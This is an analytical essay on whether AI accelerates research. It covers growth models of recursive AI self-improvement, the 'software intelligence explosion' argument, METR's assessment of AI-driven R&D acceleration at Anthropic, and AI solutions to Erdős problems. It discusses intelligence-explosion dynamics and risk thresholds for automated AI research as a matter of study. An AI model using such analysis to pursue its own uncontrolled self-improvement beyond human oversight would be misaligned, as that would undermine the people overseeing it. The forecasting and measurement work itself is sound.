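With less than infinite ability, breadth and quality can partly replace each other. Jones sets a tenfold speed-up as the mark of "transformative" AI. Reaching it takes roughly a hundredfold gain in machine productivity if AI takes over 60 percent of researchers' tasks, and only about a tenfold gain if it takes over 80 percent. (This assumes that machines do half of all research tasks at the start.)

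The value θ = −1 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found θ below zero in every field, with a median near −1. But they estimated it from differences among the people in research teams, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that enormous gains on a few tasks achieve little, but weaker evidence about AI that improves most tasks at once.

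The model also assumes, optimistically, that a laboratory can always buy more of whatever is slowing it down. That works for a shortage of statisticians. But if the laboratory is waiting for a patient to recover or a training run to finish, extra money may not shorten the wait, and the fivefold ceiling is the better guide.

### When AI supplies the effort

Up to this point people have decided how much effort goes in. Progress in AI can also add to it. Imagine that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the efficiency of AI software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. The idea production function then becomes

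growth = δ · A^λ · A^(−β) = δ · A^(λ − β)

The growth rate of A now increases as A rises if λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by 19 percent with every doubling. If λ stays at 0.75 but β is 1, it falls by 16 percent. If λ/β is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

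*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When the number is above 1, an improvement leads to further improvements larger than itself. The measured speed of AI progress doesn't show whether the number is above 1, because it can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be very fast while it is still below 1.

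### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the fullest argument that the ratio could exceed 1. It covers the case where AI can do every task in AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed.

A simple example shows how progress could either slow down or accelerate. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months there are two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers then available need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes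 three-quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings fits within eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, though nobody knows how far above human ability they lie.

Forethought measures returns with *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. On a steady path, *r* equals λ/β, and the threshold is again 1. Epoch AI estimates *r* at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

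Those estimates cover only efficiency, meaning the same results from less computing. Forethought raises them to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements after the main training and for new abilities. It then lowers them to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing supplies of chips and these AI researchers would not. Both adjustments are informed guesses. The second matters more because the range had been at or above the threshold and now extends below it.

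Progress could be fast at first even in a fizzle. If software were doubling every month when full automation arrived and *r* was 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Progress would be slower in the years after that. If *r* were 3, the doubling time would instead shrink from a month to 19 days, then 12, then under 8.

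**Experiment compute.** AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought replies that efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Careful AI researchers could also pick better experiments, catch bugs beforehand and stop each run once the answer was clear.

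The reply depends on small experiments being informative about large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work that casts doubt on this, in which Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas work only in very large models, small experiments will miss them. But developers have been building larger and larger models, so they had good reason to look for ideas that work at large scale, and they might have found other ideas if chips had been scarce. There is little direct evidence. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get. A less expensive option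 they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Training a leading model can take months, and progress can't speed up much if each generation has to wait for the previous one to finish. According to Forethought, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and still give the model ten times the effective computing. Other improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no retraining. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time will delay the acceleration but not prevent it. But companies have strong reasons to spend each gain on a larger model instead, although Forethought expects shorter runs to become more attractive when a model goes out of date within weeks.

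Forethought argues that better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. This is its reply to the traditional objection that better AI needs better chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

Trammell makes a broader version of the objection that also applies to software. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones. So a field can use only a limited amount of research effort at once, and λ does not stay constant for arbitrarily large S.

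An accurate simulator would raise that limit by letting the factory's engineers test many changes side by side. Copies of one AI model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, progress depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. To find out, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and seeing when they start duplicating each other's work.

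Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop to the technological one and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. Growth could then explode even if the software loop alone fell short of the threshold, though factories and power stations take longer to build than programs. In a more cautious review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek say that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

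### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Today people direct it and AI helps, so a gain in software adds less than proportionally to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, deal with this by splitting the loop into three links and multiplying them. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and the condition is

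return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research corresponds to λ/β. On a steady path, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The authors assume that efficiency and inputs both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. For the last link, they use the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit of its natural logarithm). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

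They have almost no evidence on the middle link, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. One extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, since one divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

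A rough check suggests that the actual figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is 9 percent a point, compounded, if spread evenly over the 16 points.

The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from engineers reporting on their own work, and a laboratory's research depends on chips as well as engineers, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller. Both corrections would lower the 9 percent. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe each point has been adding more than the one before. Laboratories don't publish what share of their research spending goes to running AI, which would help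 settle the matter.

The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and use a threefold gain a year. Another estimate on their list, by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, is tenfold. Changing only that number raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the present loop would exceed. The growth of research inputs matters just as much. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If inputs as a whole are growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

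Even a loop below the threshold speeds up progress. At 9 percent a point, the three links multiply to about 0.56, so each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, which leads to 0.32 of another, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. In the simplest version of the model, with other inputs growing as before, progress would settle at about 2.3 times the speed it would have had without the loop. METR's November estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at roughly twice its earlier speed is therefore compatible with both a loop that never sustains itself and the start of an explosion. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether the speed keeps rising after outside inputs stop growing faster, and a year of data is very little to judge that on.

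An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model needs two processes and AI improves only one of them. The resources the two require add up, so the bottleneck formula applies again, and gains on the first process soon stop mattering. Other gains have a ceiling. For example, code that already runs at 50 percent of the hardware's maximum can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and quickly takes those within its reach. A forecast based only on the first few weeks of such a harvest would be far too high.

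### The slowest step in each field

Outside AI research the feedback is weaker, because a better battery doesn't help researchers design the next one. The gain depends mostly on how much of the work AI can take over and on what work remains.

| Field | Work that AI can speed up | Slow step that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing, testing and repairing code | Deciding what to build and seeing whether people use it |
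| Mathematics | Searching for proofs and checking them | Choosing good questions and understanding the answers |
| AI research | Code, analysis, choice of experiments | Large experiments and training runs on scarce chips |
| Materials | Searching for promising compounds | Making samples and testing them |
| Drugs | Protein structures and candidate molecules | Tests in animals and people |

Jones expects the largest gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains where experiments take a large share, as in drug development and particle physics. He gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It made one step in drug research radically more productive, but someone designing a cancer drug still has to find a compound that blocks the right process without serious side effects, then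 test it in cells, animals and people. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to speed up progress first where a computer can easily check the answer. They can imagine old puzzles in mathematics being solved while messier fields progress slowly.

If a hypothetical drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, including 7 years of trials in people, AI that did everything else instantly would cut the total to 7 years, making development only about 1.7 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the trials, for instance by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably shows whether a treatment works.

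But a long final step that delays each drug need not limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI produced three times as many good candidates, and there were enough money, doctors and volunteers to test them all, three times as many drugs could win approval each year, seven years later. Candidates could also pass their trials more often if AI chose them better. Materials researchers can similarly do more research by building more laboratories, and AI companies can do so by buying more chips.

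The slow step also affects how surprising the gains can be. Forecasters can count the drug candidates entering trials, so they will know years in advance if there are unusually many, even though they can't tell which will work. But a proof or a program can be started and finished in days. Large unexpected gains are therefore more likely in mathematics and software than in medicine, even if AI ends up helping medicine just as much.

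## How much AI has sped up AI development

AI development is the natural place to look for evidence that AI makes research more productive. AI companies get the newest models first, their staff use them heavily, and much of the work is programming, which AI does well. If the first premise of the argument failed here, it would be unlikely to hold in chemistry or medicine.

### Timing developers with and without AI

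The best-known attempt to measure the effect directly is now mostly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

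The trial's participants thought they had taken 0.8 times as long as they would have without AI, but they had taken 1.19 times as long, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. That error has turned out to matter more than the slowdown, because the tools of early 2025 are long out of date but companies still ask their researchers how much AI helps them. The trial is a good reason to distrust the answers.

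METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 its researchers no longer trusted the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. To see how this could bias the result, suppose AI halves the working time of half of all developers and does nothing for the others, for an average saving of 25 percent. If half of those who benefit stay away, the trial will find a saving of only 17 percent.

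METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who applied. Some developers had started to run several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, each task could be counted as taking an hour or twenty minutes. Becker and colleagues still thought it likely that developers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but they could no longer say how much more.

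A survey avoids these problems but relies on workers' own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI around March 2026, and they estimated that the value of their work was 1.6 to 2.1 times what it would have been without AI. METR asked about speed and value separately because the two can be very different. A programmer who uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day has become much faster, but she has gained little of value if she would never have bothered with the chart otherwise. If these workers overrated AI's help by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the trial, the true multiple was between 1.1 and 1.4. Nobody has checked whether people still overrate AI's help by that much.

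### Inside Anthropic

None of this shows how fast a whole company is moving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

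METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

The main measurement is the AECI's growth rate, which since October 2025 has been 1.9 times what it was before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer version of the comparison, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

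METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that they measure the wrong thing. Team members also disagreed with each other. They had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the reliance on computing power, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce it.

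*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are treated.

It also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. These models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though thezvi concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the new data account for the rise to 1.9. Still, all three models came from one company within about four months, and whatever made one of them good probably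 helped the others too.

### How much of it AI caused

Faster progress since October 2025 could have many causes, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them. Anthropic was still increasing its training compute, but no faster than before, so this can't explain why progress sped up.

METR's guess is that AI now accounts for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This is easy to misread as a claim that AI does 80 percent of the research. It refers only to the difference between the old rate and the new one. If progress is now *g* times as fast as before, and AI is responsible for a share *a* of the increase, then

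speed without the added AI help = 1 + (1 − *a*)(*g* − 1)

and AI's own speed-up is *g* divided by that. With *g* = 1.9 and *a* = 0.8, progress would have run at 1.18 times the old rate anyway, and AI made it 1.6 times faster than that. The table applies the formula to other combinations.

| Progress relative to the earlier rate | Share of the increase due to AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 80% | 1.2× |
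| 1.4× | 50% | 1.2× |
| 1.9× | 50% | 1.3× |
| 1.9× | 80% | 1.6× |
| 3× | 80% | 2.1× |

These figures leave out the help AI was already giving before October 2025. The speed-up would be somewhat larger if measured against a company that used no AI.

The table also shows how METR's doubling and a seemingly contradictory statement from Anthropic can both be true. In its risk report of August 2026, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's doubling compares this year with earlier years, while Anthropic's statement compares its research with what it would be doing now without AI. Anthropic had become less confident in its statement, however, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

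In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The 80 percent is the weakest number in the study. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's part has grown since. For that to be right, the other causes must have faded, or at least stopped growing, around the time AI became the main cause. That could have happened if, for example, Anthropic made a one-time improvement to its training methods in autumn 2025 and then started to benefit from better coding agents. But whatever started the acceleration might still account for more than one-fifth of it today.

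### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of training compute, chips for experiments, data or ideas for better algorithms, and found no significant obstacle. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its assessment of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if a company faces no obstacles to further progress, it may have nothing that would make progress accelerate again.

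Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of what METR considered its best evidence. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

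Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and would make the risks worse. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

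thezvi takes the redactions to imply that a stronger case exists than the one METR could publish. That is possible, but METR's own description of the hidden evidence is less encouraging. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Somebody who trusts METR should therefore move towards its estimate and keep its wide range. The redactions give no reason to go beyond it.

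### Code, opinions, task shares and scores

Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI development range from less than 2 times to 12 times. Much of the spread arises because people measure different things, and the volume of code is the easiest to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This figure had stayed about constant for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself rather than only suggest code for an engineer to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. Anthropic adds that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

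**From code to research.** Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the *researcher uplift* implied by eight times as much code. This is the factor by which one researcher's total effective output has grown. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and adds standard economic assumptions. He finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic under every model he considered. He gives this as his own opinion, which others at METR don't share, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

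A simplified version shows how such an inference works. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and that her research output is the square root of the product of the two. She does best to keep splitting her time evenly, however much AI speeds up her coding. If she produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, her research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

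The figure is nearly the same even if code can't easily make up for other work. The harmonic mean, which is the average that underlies the bottleneck formula, describes this case. The researcher now gets more done by moving time to the slower part of her work. For her to end up with eight times as much code, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster, and coding falls from half of her time to about a sixth. She then does 1.7 times as much of everything else. The harmonic mean of 8 and 1.7 is about 2.7. Because the two averages give such similar results, a measure as crude as lines of code can seem to imply a lot.

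Two other assumptions matter much more. If coding used to take 30 percent of her time rather than half, the first version gives 1.9 instead of 2.8, and if it took 20 percent, 1.5. The extra code may also be less useful than the old code, because AI models can write wordy code and people who can get a program written in minutes will ask for programs they don't really need. If eight times as many lines amount to four times as much useful code, the uplift falls to 2, or to 1.5 if coding also took only 30 percent of the time.

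Even a true uplift of 2.8 would speed up the company's progress by a smaller factor. If half of that progress depends on researchers' work and half on experiments that take as long as before, the bottleneck formula gives a factor of about 1.5. Eight times as much code is therefore consistent with both METR's estimate and a considerably smaller effect.

**Self-reports.** In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

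The wording of such questions matters too. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Its author would have radically shortened his forecasts for advanced AI if he had believed the number. METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its few respondents and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used that survey to argue that AI could not yet automate research, so bad surveys can lead readers to underestimate AI's abilities as well as overestimate them.

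A 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true. Under the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold gain on 55 percent of the work doubles the company's overall speed, but so does a fourfold gain on two-thirds of the work. So even a reliable figure for the company would do little to help check employees' estimates of their own gains.

In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" under 1 percent of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. thezvi quotes Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it is plausibly automated by the end of that year.

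This index measures how work is divided between people and Claude. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks and did them as fast as people had, the index would rise by 25 points, but research would go no faster, except that people would be free for other tasks. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps with much of the rest, which the index doesn't count.

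| What is counted | Latest figure | Why it is not the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8× the 2024 level | The extra code may be worth less, and coding is only part of the work |
| Employees' own estimates | About 12× | People misjudge their gains, and some work doesn't speed up |
| Work that Claude leads | 26% | Handing over a task need not make it faster |
| Growth of the AECI | 1.9× the earlier rate | Scores also depend on compute, new ideas and the choice of tests |

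The AECI is the only one of the four that measures the result of the research, so the arguments for and against a speed-up both rest mainly on it.

### Why the speed-up may be smaller

Anthropic could have been catching up with its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration dropped to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own trend the better guide. Todd had noted in the spring that Anthropic had lagged on the ECI and might simply have caught up, which would be a one-time gain.

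A one-time jump can also look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one year a new and larger kind of model adds an extra 6 points. The index rises by 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount, then by 15 again the next. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview, which by Anthropic's own fit was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months' worth of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about 1 point above that trend.

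dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways to test this reading. The version with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The jump accounts for part of METR's 1.9, but progress after it is still much faster than before.

Todd had also suspected that Anthropic used far more training compute for Mythos Preview, because the model cost about five times as much to use. That would have brought future progress forward without making the pace sustainable. METR later saw the compute figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its finding is better evidence than Todd's inference from prices.

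However, other inputs could have grown faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, among others, point to rising inputs. More researchers, more chips for experiments and more money for data would all speed up progress without making anyone more productive. Spending on AI agents, by contrast, counts in favour of the first premise because it buys AI assistance. But a company that doubles its pace by spending many times more on agents may need another large increase in spending to speed up again.

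The AECI is made of tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. AI companies train their models largely on gradable problems, so progress should be fastest there.

A given rise on the index is also hard to translate into practical terms. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into METR's time horizon. The index implied that the horizon rose from 12 hours to 87 in two months, which is nearly three doublings. METR's tests could not confirm or refute this, because they become unreliable above 16 hours.

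Naam draws on records of how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI in real work. He argues that the tasks AI completes there at 80 percent success are far shorter than well-known forecasts implied, and he finds the gap growing every month. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

These records are valuable because they cover tasks that somebody needed done. But researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it harder ones as it improves. The length of task it can complete with 80 percent success could then grow slowly even as the agent became much more useful, just as a doctor's success rate can fall when she takes more difficult patients. Naam has not tested METR's estimate directly, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released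 anything as detailed.

His evidence also bears more heavily on the forecast that AI will soon carry out months of research unaided than on the claim that it doubles the speed of research. To work unaided for that long, AI would have to succeed reliably at long, messy tasks. But an assistant that fails one time in five can still save a researcher half her time if she notices the failures quickly and the successes are worth having. METR reports that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

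In a small experiment described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work alone on research questions from two machine learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

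Two papers can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic now has stronger models. The original papers may also have favoured their own approach. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The agents could do the clearly specified work but fell short when judging whether the result answered the question. If AI makes engineering take very little time and effort but leaves that judgement to people, it will speed up research a good deal and then reach the limit described by the bottleneck formula.

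### Why it may be larger

METR's figure could also understate the current speed, because it is an average since October 2025 and some of the growth rates that METR examined had recently increased again. If AI progress was 1.4 times as fast as before at the start of the year and 2.4 times as fast by the end, the average would be 1.9, but 2.4 would be more relevant to next year. One would also expect progress to speed up like this if AI's contribution has been growing.

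Better AI assistants lead to better models only after a delay. A model that finished training in September owes much of its quality to ideas and experiments from months before, when Anthropic's researchers had weaker AI. dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long. If so, the scores so far would hardly reflect the help that researchers get from the newest internal models.

Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which could hide some of the improvement. Kinniment and colleagues, who evaluated public models for METR, found that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR also saw signs that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, though critics of benchmarks usually expect the opposite.

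The two lists of possible errors mostly concern different quantities, so they don't cancel out. The case for a lower figure is strongest for how much better AI has become at open-ended research, while the case for a higher one is strongest for its current speed on checkable tasks. Someone could accept both and conclude that Anthropic's models are improving more than twice as fast at programming and mathematics, but much less than twice as fast at deciding what to investigate.

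### The first premise in AI development

The first premise, that AI raises the amount or productivity of research effort, is very probably true of AI development in 2026. METR found that the models themselves were improving faster, ruled out the most obvious alternative cause, and found that AI was assisting throughout the work. The premise therefore doesn't depend on the employees' estimates or the count of lines of code, both of which could be far too high.

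The size of the effect is much less certain. If AI caused between half and four-fifths of the acceleration, METR's range for that acceleration implies that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. A speedup at the lower end would be hard to notice from outside the company. At METR's central figure of about 1.6, a company makes as much progress in a year as it would otherwise make in about 19 months.

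The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and the lower figure for all developers suggests that Anthropic's figure should not be applied to the whole industry. OpenAI and Google presumably gain from AI too, since their staff use similar tools, but no outsider has studied their rate of progress in comparable depth.

A faster year also doesn't show that the next will be faster still. AI's contribution would have to keep growing, and the best sign of that so far is METR's impression that it grew during 2026. Estimating the speed-up for each half-year, using the same tasks and method, would test this. Anthropic has most of the data needed, and publishing AECI scores for its internal models every six months would reveal less to competitors than the details it redacted.

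## How much AI has sped up science and other work

Chemists, doctors and most software firms get new models later than AI companies do. Any gain in their work then depends on several steps. A researcher finishes a task faster, which may lead to more finished work, such as papers or programs. Other people then have to accept the work as correct, and somebody has to use it. A study that measures only how fast people finish tasks can find an enormous speed-up in a field where little else has changed.

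Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because a computer can check a proof.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had only found existing papers containing the answers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who lists Erdős's problems on a website, had marked these ten "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

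AI systems did solve some Erdős problems over the following months, but the problems vary enormously in difficulty, and companies disclosed little about how often they had tried and failed. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to pick the unsolved problems he considered most significant and difficult. He picked 68, and guessed that AI had so far solved only three to five problems of that standard. Erdős died in 1996, so all 68 had gone unsolved for at least 30 years.

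Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which five models each attempted every problem once, without human guidance and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a persuasive but wrong argument couldn't succeed. A model with the right argument could still fail if it ran out of money while translating the argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

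GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets, and it solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, because Astra made 172 attempts at problems it never solved. A company that quotes only the cost of its successes can make discovery look far cheaper than it is.

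This was the situation on 1 September. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but OpenAI published many of them in a single release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, a rough estimate of the model's success rate is 9 percent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

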